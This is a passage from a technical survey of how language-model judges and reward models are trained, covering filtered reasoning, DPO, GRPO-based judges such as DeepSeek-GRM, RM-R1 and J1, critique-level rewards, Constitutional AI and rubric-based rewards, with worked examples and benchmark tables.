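- **Explanations written from the label.** A model sees which answer won and explains why. The judge then learns to produce the explanation and the verdict without seeing the label.
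- **Filtered reasoning.** The judge reasons about a pair and gives a verdict. If the verdict matches the label, the text joins the training data. The method comes from the Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR, a 2022 technique for teaching models to solve problems.
- **Preference training.** The judge learns from its wrong judgements as well, by making texts that led to the right verdict more likely than texts that led to the wrong one.

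The last method uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts without a separate reward model. Let p be the probability of a whole judgement, reasoning and verdict together, under the judge in training, and let p₀ be its probability under the judge before training. The loss for a pair is

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p(right) / p₀(right)) − ln(p(wrong) / p₀(wrong))])

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), and β, which was 1 in these experiments, sets how strongly the method holds the judge to its starting point. Before training both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the right judgement becomes 1.5 times as likely and the wrong one half as likely, the bracket is ln 1.5 − ln 0.5 = 1.10 and the loss falls to 0.29.

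The team split the data into three parts and trained for three rounds, with the latest judge writing the reasoning for each new part. The table gives accuracy after the last round, both for a single judgement and for a majority vote over 32 judgements.

| Training text | UltraFeedback, 1 vote | UltraFeedback, 32 votes | RewardBench, 1 vote | RewardBench, 32 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered reasoning | 66.1 | 67.4 | 75.5 | 77.1 |
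| Right against wrong reasoning | 72.1 | 73.6 | 79.2 | 82.6 |
| Explanations from the label | 71.2 | 73.2 | 67.6 | 69.5 |

On UltraFeedback, training on filtered reasoning did not improve on the untrained judge, which scored 68% with 32 votes. Preference training reached 73.9%, according to the paper's main text, while direct classification and the classical scalar model both scored about 73 to 74%.

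Chance probably explains much of the difference. A judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time. Suppose it can identify the better answer in 36% of pairs and guesses in the other 64%. It then gets 36 + 32 = 68% right, and nearly half of the "correct" judgements that pass the filter are lucky guesses with worthless reasoning. The filter also discards every pair the judge got wrong, so the training data contains no examples marked as reasoning to avoid. Preference training has the same lucky guesses among its good examples, but it also makes the reasoning that led to mistakes less likely.

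The advantage of reasoning appeared on unfamiliar data. According to the main text, preference training scored 81.9% on RewardBench and direct classification 78.9%, with the classical model lower still. The difference was largest on safety questions, where preference training reached 91.0%, compared with 81.8% for the best model that writes no reasoning.

The contrast was starker in a second experiment, which used training pairs from UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, code and logic problems. The classical model scored about 94% on held-out pairs from that dataset, against 90.2% for the preference-trained judge. But on RewardBench's reasoning questions, the classical model did worse than random guessing, while the preference-trained judge scored 87.2%. The untrained judge scored 76.6% on the same questions, so the classical model had learned something specific to its training set.

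However, these scores used 32 votes. With a single judgement, the UltraFeedback judge from preference training scored 79.2% on RewardBench, while direct classification, which writes only a letter, scored 78.9%. Almost all of the advantage over direct classification in that experiment therefore depended on voting.

### Explanations written with the answer in view

Explaining a known verdict is easier than reaching one, and the method yields an explanation for every pair, including those the judge would have got wrong. Mahan and colleagues found that it works well on data similar to the training data and badly on other data. The judge's RewardBench accuracy with 32 votes fell from 75.8% after the first round to 71.9% after the second and 69.5% after the third, while its UltraFeedback accuracy barely changed. When trained with the UltraInteract data, it reached 90.8% on held-out pairs but only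 58.2% on RewardBench.

Mahan and colleagues suspect the same mismatch that hurt CLoud. The explanations differ from what the judge would write by itself, so on unfamiliar questions it produces text unlike anything in its training data. The judge may also learn to argue for one answer before comparing them, because it imitates explanations written by a model that already knew the winner. The experiment can't show whether either reason is correct, partly because the team trained this judge with a learning rate 20 times higher than the others. That alone could make a model fit its training data closely and lose more general abilities.

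Training on reasoning from other models gives mixed support for the mismatch explanation. After training on GPT-4's filtered reasoning, the 8B judge scored 62.9% on UltraFeedback and 69.6% on RewardBench, worse than with no training. Two more rounds on its own reasoning raised its scores to 71.7% and 78.3%, which fits the explanation. Training on reasoning from Llama 3.1 70B instead gave higher initial scores of 70.5% and 77.1%. But RewardBench accuracy fell to 63.4% after two more rounds on the judge's own reasoning, which the explanation does not predict.

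For mathematics, *Generative Verifiers* offers a better version of the idea. The Google DeepMind team wanted explanations of whether a solution is correct. They noted that keeping only explanations with the right verdict leaves many poor ones, because a yes-or-no guess is right half the time. So they gave the explaining model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, a reference solution that reached the right answer, and then filtered its explanations by verdict. They left the reference solution out of the text used to train the verifier, a smaller Gemma model. Unlike a label, which only gives the correct verdict, a reference solution helps the explaining model find the actual mistake. Explanations written with the reference produced a clearly better verifier.

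In one test problem, a songwriter spends 4 hours writing, half as long recording and 90 minutes editing, and the task is to find what percentage of the total time was spent editing. The proposed solution divides 90 by the total of 7.5 hours and gets 12%. A classical verifier gave this solution a 0.84 chance of being correct. The generative verifier wrote that the editing time should be in hours, which makes the answer 20%, and gave the solution an average score of 0.25 across 32 explanations.

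This verifier did generalize, although another model had written its training text. It learned only from grade-school problems, yet using it to pick the best of 32 solutions raised Gemini's success rate on competition problems from 28% to 44.6%. It matched the classical verifier's best-of-32 result with about five solutions, 6.4 times fewer, but it generated 32 explanations of each, or about 160 in all. A version that answered "Yes" or "No" without explaining performed about as well as the classical verifier or slightly better, so the improvement came mainly from the reasoning rather than from replacing the scalar layer with a word.

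Developers have since returned to explanations written to justify a known label, mostly because this turns old preference data into training text. *GRAM-R²* (2025) trained a model on about 40,500 examples to justify a given preference, then had it write justifications for a million labelled pairs. It draws on several candidate justifications for each pair. *RationalRewards* (2026) applies the method to judging generated images. Its teacher model receives the human preference as a hint and writes the reasons for it, and a student model learns to predict both the reasons and the preference from the images alone. The teacher wrote better explanations with the hint than without it.

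### Filtering at a larger scale

Filtered reasoning also remains in use, although it was the weakest method on UltraFeedback in Mahan and colleagues' comparison. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses it to train a family of judges called FARE on 2.5 million examples. For each example, the judge writes four judgements. The method adds one of the correct ones, chosen at random, to the training data and drops the example if none is correct. After each batch, the updated judge writes the judgements for the next. Xu and colleagues chose this method because a teacher model's text would not match the judge's own, and because reinforcement learning takes too much computing at this scale. They also remove the critique from a fixed share of the examples so that part of the training focuses on the verdict.

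FARE-20B scored 64.3% on JudgeBench, compared with 60.0% for J1, a 70-billion-parameter judge that Meta researchers trained by reinforcement learning. The gap is limited evidence about the training methods, because FARE-20B's base model, gpt-oss-20B, scored 59.4% before this training. Filtering added 4.9 points on JudgeBench, 0.6 on RM-Bench and 15 on When2Call, a test of judging how models use software tools. These results are still better than those of Mahan and colleagues, possibly because of the amount of data. The variety of tasks may also have helped, since only a third of FARE's examples are pairs, and a judge is less likely to find the faulty step in a long solution by luck than to pick the better of two answers.

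Researchers also use filtered text to prepare judges for reinforcement learning. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a judge that can run code while it reasons. One version first trains on about 10,000 filtered judgements by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Another has no teacher model and alternates between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on its own filtered judgements.

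### Right verdicts for bad reasons

All these filters check the verdict but not the reasoning. *R-Align* (2026) calls a correct verdict with unsound reasoning "spurious correctness", and *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) argues that training on verdicts alone can't align a judge's reasoning with human judgement. A judge that picks the better answer for a bad reason may well pick the worse one when that reason no longer coincides with quality.

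Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, address this with the same two stages as in 2024, fine-tuning and then preference training. Their method, DECERT, samples eight judgements of each pair, three from GPT-4o and five from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. Other models then grade the reasoning on whether its claims hold up, whether it covers the differences that matter, and whether it supports the verdict. The method needs no human-written explanations. The overall grade is the geometric mean of the three grades, so one serious weakness lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. Grades of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43.

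The total score Q for a judgement combines the verdict with this grade q:

Q = (O + λq) / (1 + λ)

O is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, a right verdict with poor reasoning (q = 0.1) scores 0.70, and a wrong verdict with good reasoning (q = 0.9) scores 0.30. Correctness therefore always outweighs reasoning quality. When the eight verdicts include both right and wrong ones, the highest- and lowest-scoring judgements form a pair for preference training. When all eight are right, the judgements with the best and worst reasoning form a pair, provided their grades are far enough apart. About 3,000 of the 8,000 training pairs were of this second kind.

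Sun and colleagues compared DECERT with training on verdicts alone, using the same source data. Average accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench rose from 51.2% to 54.8% for a judge based on Llama 3.1 8B and from 60.9% to 64.1% for one based on Qwen3. Part of the gain may come from extra training pairs, because verdict-only training cannot form a pair when all eight verdicts are right.

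## Training judges by reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning and preference training use judgements that developers collect in advance and at most refresh between rounds. In reinforcement learning, the judge writes new judgements throughout training and receives a reward for each based on whether the verdict matches the label. A program can check this match even when the user's request has no checkable answer. If the user asked for a poem, for example, the program checks whether the judge picked the poem that the labeller preferred.

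### One update, step by step

Several teams published versions of this method in April and May 2025, with nearly identical reward rules. For a pair of answers, the usual rule is:

reward = 1 if the verdict matches the label, −1 otherwise

GRPO then treats the judge as the policy. Suppose the judge writes four judgements of one pair of answers, and three of them pick the answer labelled as better. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and −1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. The right judgements each get an advantage of 0.58, and the wrong one gets −1.73. Every token in a judgement gets that judgement's advantage, so training makes the right judgements more likely, including their criteria and critiques. Nobody has to write example critiques, but the judge's critiques improve only to the extent that better ones lead to right verdicts more often.

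Some teams give a wrong verdict a reward of 0 instead of −1. The advantages are the same either way, because GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation.

If all four verdicts for a pair are right, or all four are wrong, the judge learns nothing from that pair. This happens about 66% of the time for pairs the judge gets right 90% of the time, but only about 16% of the time for pairs it gets right 60% of the time. Developers therefore try to remove easy pairs before training.

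### DeepSeek-GRM and self-written principles

DeepSeek-GRM's training method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, teaches the judge to first write principles, which are criteria suited to the request, then critique the answers against them, and finally score the answers.

An early experiment suggested that training judges to write principles was worthwhile. Liu, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write principles for difficult chat comparisons and kept those that led to correct scores. These principles raised the accuracy of an untrained Gemma model with 27 billion parameters from 59.1% to 68.0%, while principles the model wrote itself raised it to 64.0%. Because the researchers used the labels to select GPT-4o's principles, the experiment shows how much good principles can help, but a judge still has to learn to find them.

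The first training stage is fine-tuning on filtered judgements. A larger model, DeepSeek-V2.5, judges each example three times. The team drops every judgement that doesn't score the labelled best answer highest. If all three judgements are right, the team drops the whole example as too easy. Some examples are too hard for the larger model, so the team also samples judgements with the best answer named in the prompt, and keeps those that score it highest. The critiques in these hinted judgements sometimes take shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. The stage uses 186,000 filtered judgements and about 1.07 million general instruction-following examples.

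The second stage is GRPO on 237,000 examples, with four judgements of each. A judgement earns 1 if the best answer gets the highest score and −1 otherwise, so a tie for first place counts as wrong. A strong penalty for moving away from the starting model preserves the format, in place of a reward for correct formatting. With a weaker penalty, the judge's performance tended to collapse on parts of the benchmarks, such as ordinary chat. Together the two stages took about 35 hours on 128 A100 processors, or roughly 4,450 processor-hours.

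The team then removed parts of the method and measured the average score over four benchmarks:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 69.9 |
| No principles | 67.5 |
| No reinforcement learning | 68.8 |
| No filtered judgements | 68.7 |
| Neither filtered judgements nor reinforcement learning | 66.1 |

Filtered judgements and reinforcement learning each add more than 2.5 points alone, but only 3.8 together, so the judge seems to learn much the same thing from both. Having the judge write principles adds 2.4 points, about twice what reinforcement learning adds to a judge already trained on filtered judgements. The principles also help other models. GPT-4o's accuracy on the difficult chat comparisons rose from 76.1% to 78.1% when it used DeepSeek-GRM's principles, but did not improve when it used its own.

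The scores in the table come from greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Voting needs judgements that differ, so the team switched to random sampling, which lowered the score for a single judgement to 67.9. Voting over 8 judgements raised the score to 70.6, and voting over 32 raised it to 71.0. Filtering the 32 judgements with the meta reward model raised it further, to 72.8. Of the 2.7 points gained from 8 votes, 2.0 offset the loss from random sampling.

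Reinforcement learning made voting more useful. With random sampling, the judge trained only by fine-tuning scored 67.8 with one judgement, almost the same as the final judge, but only 69.3 with 8 votes.

DeepSeek-GRM was weakest on questions with known answers. On PPE Correctness, a benchmark of paired answers to mathematics, science, coding and similar questions, it picked the correct answer 59.8% of the time, while a scalar model built on the same base model reached 66.7%. When the prompt included the known answer, DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy rose to 91.6%. It therefore had more trouble finding the right answer than comparing the two responses with it.

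### RM-R1 and solving the problem first

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) prompts the judge to classify each request as chat or reasoning. For reasoning tasks, which include mathematics and code, the judge writes its own solution and compares both answers with it. For chat, it writes a rubric with weighted criteria, justifies the weights and compares the answers on each criterion.

Training again has two stages. In the first, stronger models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write about 8,700 judgements, each explaining why the labelled answer is better, and the judge learns to reproduce them (distillation). In the second, GRPO trains the judge on the other preference pairs, with rewards of 1 and −1. Mahan and colleagues had found that explanations written from the label transferred badly to new data. Chen and colleagues likewise describe distilled judges as prone to overfitting,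 and they added the second stage for that reason.

On RewardBench, a judge with 32 billion parameters scored 89.5% with reinforcement learning alone. Asking it for rubrics or solutions raised the score to 90.1%, classifying the request first raised it to 90.8%, and distillation raised it to 91.4%.

The more informative comparison is with judges that write only a verdict. Chen and colleagues trained these on the same data and measured average accuracy over three benchmarks:

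| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Distillation, then verdicts only | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 | 77.8 |
| Distillation only | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 79.2 |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |

The full method beats verdict-only training by 3.8 points on average, with a gain of 7.1 points on RMB, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness, but only 0.5 on RewardBench. Most of the RMB gain came from distillation on fewer than 9,000 examples, and further training on verdicts alone eliminated it. Reinforcement learning preserved the gain and added 2.0 points to the average. Both methods use the same preference labels, but the full method also benefits from the stronger models' explanations.

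The paper illustrates the effect of distillation with a user's question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge trained only by reinforcement learning writes a rubric of relevance, comprehensiveness and clarity, and prefers a tidy list that includes some doubtful symptoms. RM-R1, which was also trained by distillation, puts accuracy first, with a weight of 40%, and chooses the other answer.

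### Synthetic pairs and both orders

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained judges at Meta without human preference labels. It used 17,000 pairs of better and worse answers to real user requests. To produce each worse answer, a language model altered the request and answered the altered version. Another 5,000 pairs came from mathematics problems, with a wrong solution as the worse answer.

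Meta trained an earlier judge, EvalPlanner, on the same 22,000 pairs as J1, using two rounds of DPO, so the two can be compared fairly directly. With 8 billion parameters, J1 scored 59.8% and EvalPlanner 54.1% on the whole PPE benchmark, which combines human preferences with the correctness questions. With 70 billion, they scored 69.6% and 67.9%. On RewardBench, the larger EvalPlanner scored slightly higher than J1, 93.8% to 93.3%.

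Training on the synthetic pairs improved the larger judge's ability to find errors more than its ability to predict what people like. Its accuracy on PPE's correctness questions rose from 65.7% to 72.9%, but its agreement with human preferences rose only from 65.9% to 66.3%. This fits the training data, in which the worse answer either misses the request or contains a mistake.

J1 also tries to reduce position bias during training. Each batch includes both orders of every pair it contains, and in one version the judge earns a reward only if it is right in both. For the smaller judge, this raised the share of PPE Correctness pairs that it got right in both orders from 39.1% to 43.9%. The share of verdicts that changed with the order fell from 36.8% to 28.7%.

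The team also trained a pointwise judge on the same pairs. It scores each answer separately from 0 to 10, and both judgements earn a reward if the preferred answer scores higher. This judge was right on 53.8% of PPE Correctness pairs and the pairwise judge on 43.9%, but the measure is stricter for pairwise judges, which must be right in both orders. A pairwise judge that guessed independently in each order would be right on only 25% of pairs, while a pointwise judge with random scores would be right on nearly half. The pointwise judge also gave equal scores to 9.4% of pairs. If a coin toss settled these ties, its accuracy would be 58.5%, almost the same as the pairwise judge's accuracy in a single order.

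In another test, Whitehouse and colleagues changed the reward for a wrong verdict from 0 to −1. Accuracy fell from 73.4% to 70.8% on RM-Bench and rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on JudgeBench. The two rules produce the same advantages under standard GRPO unless some judgements have no readable verdict, so much of the difference is probably chance. A gap of two or three points on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence if a team trained each judge only once.

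### Starting from a model that already reasons

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses no examples of judging. Its judges, called RRMs, start from models that had already learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The paper then trains them with GRPO on about 420,000 preference pairs, using rewards of 1 and −1. Some of the labels come from GPT-4o, and many others come from programs that check answers to questions with known results.

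For comparison, the team trained a judge called DirectJudge on the same pairs and base models to give its verdict without reasoning. These are their accuracies on RewardBench:

| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectJudge, 7B | 86.0 | 69.7 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.2 |
| RRM, 7B | 87.7 | 70.4 | 80.7 | 90.0 | 82.2 |
| DirectJudge, 32B | 96.1 | 85.1 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 90.4 |
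| RRM, 32B | 94.7 | 81.1 | 90.7 | 98.3 | 91.2 |

Written reasoning helped greatly on mathematics and code. Results elsewhere were mixed, and the smaller judge lost 4.8 points on safety while the larger one lost 4.0 on hard chat. The overall gain at 32B was 0.8 points, close to the 0.5 points that RM-R1 gained over verdict-only training on the same benchmark. On PandaLM, a test set with human preference labels, the larger RRM agreed with the labels 78.8% of the time, compared with 76.7% for DirectJudge.

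### A second reading

In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) noticed that an earlier reasoning judge covered many criteria but examined none of them closely. Their judge, BR-RM, works in two turns. In the first, it picks a few criteria from a list of nine, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes possible weaknesses in each answer. In the second, it rereads the answers with those weaknesses in mind and gives its verdict. Instructions for each type of task also set priorities, so that correctness comes before clarity when accuracy matters most.

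The reward is 0 for a right verdict, −10 for a wrong one and −100 for a judgement that breaks the two-turn format. Both turns receive the same reward, so ordinary GRPO software can train the judge. The large penalty makes the judge learn the format first. In a group with two right verdicts, one wrong verdict and one badly formatted judgement, the advantages are 0.65, 0.65, 0.42 and −1.72, so training makes even the wrong verdict more likely. Once the judge follows the format reliably, the reward depends only on the verdict.

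Jiao and colleagues report that their judge had the best overall results among those they compared on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB. The other judges had different base models and training data, so this comparison can't show how much the second turn contributed.

### Right verdicts with flawed critiques

Like the filters for fine-tuning data, all these rewards depend on the verdict but not on the reasons for it. For example, RM-R1's judgement about sickle-cell disease calls vision loss atypical of the disease, although sickle-shaped cells can block blood vessels in the eye and damage sight. The verdict matched the label, so during training this judgement would have earned the full reward, and GRPO would have made the medical error more likely along with the rest of the text.

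Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often judges reach the right verdict with a flawed critique. They used HelpSteer3, a preference dataset that includes people's written reasons, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each judge's critique with the human one. The critique was flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's own correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1. Models rarely reached the right answer through invalid reasoning in mathematics, where a lucky guess is much less likely.

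The percentages depend on what counts as flawed. A critique that misses the labeller's main point may still identify another real fault. But the paper's examples include plain errors. In one, a judge prefers the better of two answers about the French Revolution for its structure, but calls both factually correct even though the worse one contains historical mistakes.

The team's remedy, RM-NLHF, adds a reward for agreeing with the human critique. A model extracts the main points from both critiques and measures their overlap. The team first tested this measure on a small sample of 49 critiques that they had labelled by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 36 of them when it assessed directly whether a critique was sound, and on 45 when it compared main points with the human critique. GPT-5 mini, the cheaper model that the team used in training, was right on 24 and 42 respectively.

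A judgement now earns 0 if its verdict is wrong, 1 if the verdict is right, and 1 + λ if the verdict is right and the critique overlaps enough with the human one. With λ = 0.5, a group with one right verdict backed by a sound critique, two right verdicts with flawed critiques and one wrong verdict gets rewards of 1.5, 1, 1 and 0, and advantages of 1.15, 0.23, 0.23 and −1.61. Without the bonus, all three right verdicts would have an advantage of 0.58. Right verdicts with flawed critiques are still reinforced, but much less than those with sound critiques. The judge can now also learn from easy pairs, where all four verdicts are right, if only some of the critiques earn the bonus.

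The judge can receive the bonus only when its verdict is correct. When the team also gave the bonus for wrong verdicts, average accuracy fell, and overlap with human critiques stagnated or declined late in training.

Most preference pairs have no human critique, so RM-NLHF trains a scalar model to predict the bonus reward for those pairs. This model keeps training alongside the judge because the judge's critiques change, and a fixed predictor would become less accurate. Giving the bonus only to pairs with human critiques produced worse results than using no bonus at all. Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute this to inconsistent rewards between the two kinds of pairs.

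For a judge with 7 billion parameters, the critique reward raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4% with the same 164,000 training pairs. The paper reports the second figure as 64.8%, but that average omits one of the harder benchmarks, so the gain is 1.9 points instead of 3.2. Accuracy rose on all seven benchmarks, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The critique reward lengthened each training step by 26% for this judge and 17% for one with 32 billion parameters.

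The critiques also became more varied. They contained 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the judge trained on verdicts alone. Words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" became more common, while "comprehensive" and "clear" became rarer. The critiques were also more useful for revising answers. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote a small model's programs using only the critiques as guidance, 87.2% of the rewritten programs passed their tests, compared with 82.3% for the verdict-only judge's critiques.

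### Checking a critique point by point

A similarity score indicates that a critique is poor but not what it lacks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, keep that information. Their method trains two helper models alongside the judge. One reads the request and both answers and lists the key points that a good critique should cover. The other checks the judge's critique against this list and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With m, u and e as the numbers of points in these three groups, the critique's score is

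q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that matches three of five points, leaves one out and gets one wrong scores 6 / (6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67. If it had left out both remaining points, it would have scored 6 / 8 = 0.75, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission does. The reward is 1 + λq for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

The method also uses the key points when every judgement in a group is wrong, which would otherwise give GRPO no training signal. It picks one of these judgements and asks the judge to try again, providing the list of missing and incorrect points but not the label. If the new verdict is right, the new judgement replaces the old one in the group. But with only two options, any revision that switches the verdict is accepted, even if its reasoning is poor.

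The helper models first train on 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs with human critiques, which a stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, turns into lists of key points. The helper that writes such lists then trains further on those pairs and 48,000 others that have only preference labels. It gets a higher reward if scoring with its list ranks correct verdicts above incorrect ones. Where a human critique exists, the list should also rank judgements that share a verdict in the same order as the human key points would. The finished judge runs without either helper, so it costs no more to run.

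Li and colleagues compared several training methods on two base models, drawing on the same collection of 60,000 pairs. These are average accuracies over seven benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3, 4B | Gemma 3, 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 65.8 | 66.9 |
| GRPO on verdicts | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

EnGRICH beat verdict-only GRPO on every benchmark with both models, by about three points on average. RM-NLHF roughly tied with GRPO despite its earlier success. This version used different base models and just over a third as many training pairs, so its benefit may depend on the setting. GRPO's lead over DPO was also small, which suggests that J1's larger advantage over EvalPlanner at 8 billion parameters isn't typical.

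Removing parts of EnGRICH lowered the Gemma judge's average from 70.3% to 69.3% without the second attempts and to 68.2% without the critique reward. Removing the critique reward also raised the share of right verdicts with unreliable critiques from 17% to 26%. When the model that lists key points stopped learning after its initial training on human critiques, the average fell to 66.7%, slightly below verdict-only GRPO. So the human critiques were not enough by themselves, and the method also had to adapt the lessons from them to other kinds of requests. The verdict-only judge also lacked Qwen3.7-Max's lists of key points, so part of EnGRICH's advantage may come from that stronger model rather than from the human critiques.

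Both teams also used their judges to train policies for 100 steps of GRPO. In the RM-NLHF experiment, the policy trained with the RM-NLHF judge beat the one trained with the verdict-only judge in 52% of comparisons and lost in 39%, averaged over four judge models, with the rest ties. Its answers were shorter, so a preference for longer answers doesn't explain the result. In the EnGRICH experiment, the starting policy scored 84.8% on IFEval, which uses programs to check whether answers follow precise instructions. Training with the verdict-only judge lowered this to 83.7%, and training with the EnGRICH judge raised it to 87.1%. On Arena-Hard, where GPT-5.5 judged the answers, the policy's score rose from 15.2 to 19.2 with the verdict-only judge and to 21.4 with the EnGRICH judge.

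## Principles, rubrics and how laboratories use them

Most of the judges described so far learned their standards from preference labels, and some, like DeepSeek-GRM, also wrote their own principles for each request. A developer can instead write the standards into the judge's prompt, either as a few principles that apply to every conversation or as a list of criteria for a single question. People can read these standards, and the developer can change them without collecting new human labels.

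### Constitutional AI

The best-known early example is *Constitutional AI*, by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic. They trained an assistant to avoid harm without using any human labels of harmful answers. Instead, they wrote a list of 16 principles, which they called a constitution. One was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

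Training began with a model that had been trained only to be helpful. It answered 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. People wrote about a quarter of the prompts, and a language model wrote the rest. The model then criticized and rewrote each answer four times, using a randomly drawn principle each time. In the paper's example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model names an app for it. The model then criticizes its answer as an invasion of privacy and rewrites it to advise against the hacking. The team fine-tuned a fresh model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers.

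Small models produced more harmful revisions when they did not criticize their answers first, but large models' revisions were about as harmless without critiques as with them. Many of the largest model's critiques were inaccurate or overstated. The team kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent.

The second stage replaced human labels of harm with labels from a language model. The fine-tuned model generated two answers to each harmful prompt. Another language model received both answers and a randomly drawn principle, and gave a probability that each answer was the better one, which served as the preference label. The team combined the 182,831 labelled pairs with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a scalar reward model on them, and used it for reinforcement learning as in ordinary RLHF.

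In one version, the labelling model reasoned before choosing. This pushed its probabilities close to 0 or 1, as it does with later judges. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6. A label of 0.6 trains the scalar model towards a score gap of 0.41, compared with 4.6 for a label of 0.99. Without the limit, the policy learned to give more extreme answers.

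Crowdworkers found the resulting policies less harmful than policies trained on human labels, at a given level of helpfulness. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the human labels, because Anthropic had collected them under instructions that led workers to reward evasive answers, while the crowdworkers in the new test were told to prefer answers that explained their objections. Still, written principles are easier to correct. The team could reword a principle and have the model relabel the pairs, whereas correcting the human labels would have meant collecting them again. The team did reword principles when some policies became too accusatory, and the policies' behaviour seemed to improve.

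### Labelling once or reading every rollout

In Constitutional AI, a language model applies the principles to label each pair of answers once, before reinforcement learning begins. The reinforcement learning runs drew on about 1.28 million prompts. If a judge had scored 16 rollouts per prompt, a typical number for GRPO, it would have processed more than 20 million answers instead of 182,831 pairs. It would also have to score new answers in every later training run, while a scalar reward model can serve several runs.

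However, if the policy develops a new bad behaviour during reinforcement learning, the scalar model has to extrapolate from older answers without the principles as input. A judge used during training receives both the new answers and the principles. Using a judge also lets a developer change a principle halfway through training without labelling new pairs and fitting another scalar model.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

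General principles leave the judge to decide what they mean for a particular request. A rubric is more specific, and developers often write one for each prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a study from the data company Scale AI, give the usual formula. Let w(j) be the weight of criterion j, and let c(j) be 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. With k criteria,

reward = [w(1)c(1) + … + w(k)c(k)] / [w(1) + … + w(k)]

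Dividing the weighted sum of criterion scores by the total weight keeps rewards between 0 and 1 when the weights are positive, no matter how many criteria a prompt has. Checking a mathematics answer against the known result is the special case with one criterion.

A judge usually checks each criterion separately, but the scales vary. The judge in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) answers yes, partly or no. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, the judge gives each criterion a whole-number score from 0 to 4. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a program instead of a judge wherever a program can check the criterion. A judge can also read the entire rubric and give one overall score, which requires fewer calls to the judge but doesn't show how much each criterion counted.

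The following example uses four criteria and their weights from a medical rubric by Gunjal and colleagues. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives a total of 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. Three invented answers show how the scoring formula works. Answer A explains everything well but recommends the full 780 mEq. Answer B states only the safe dose. Answer C gives the safe dose with its calculation.

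| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq (safety) | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shows the calculation | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Interprets the patient's blood values | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Weighted average** | | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| **Reward if the safety criterion overrides** | | 0 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The weighted average scores the dangerous answer A above the safe answer B. If these were the three rollouts in a GRPO group, their advantages would be 0.20, −1.31 and 1.11, so training would make A slightly more likely. The override sets the reward to zero whenever an answer fails the safety criterion. The advantages then become −1.12, −0.19 and 1.31, so training would discourage A the most.

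*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* also combines criteria so that extra merits can't make up for a critical failure. But an override makes the reward depend heavily on one verdict. If the judge wrongly decides that an answer is unsafe, the answer loses all credit for its other merits.

The same problem of trading one quality against another arises when a rubric is only part of the reward. *DEEPRUBRIC* gives the rubric score a weight of 0.5, formatting and citations 0.2 each, and use of the search tool 0.1. A report that earns half the rubric score but full marks for everything else gets 0.75. One that earns 90% of the rubric score and half marks for the rest gets only 0.70, although its content is much better.

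### Who writes the criteria

Experts write the most trusted rubrics. HealthBench, a test built from 5,000 medical conversations, has about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. Training requires rubrics for thousands of prompts, so developers usually have a language model write them, often from a reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o and o3-mini in this way for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question.

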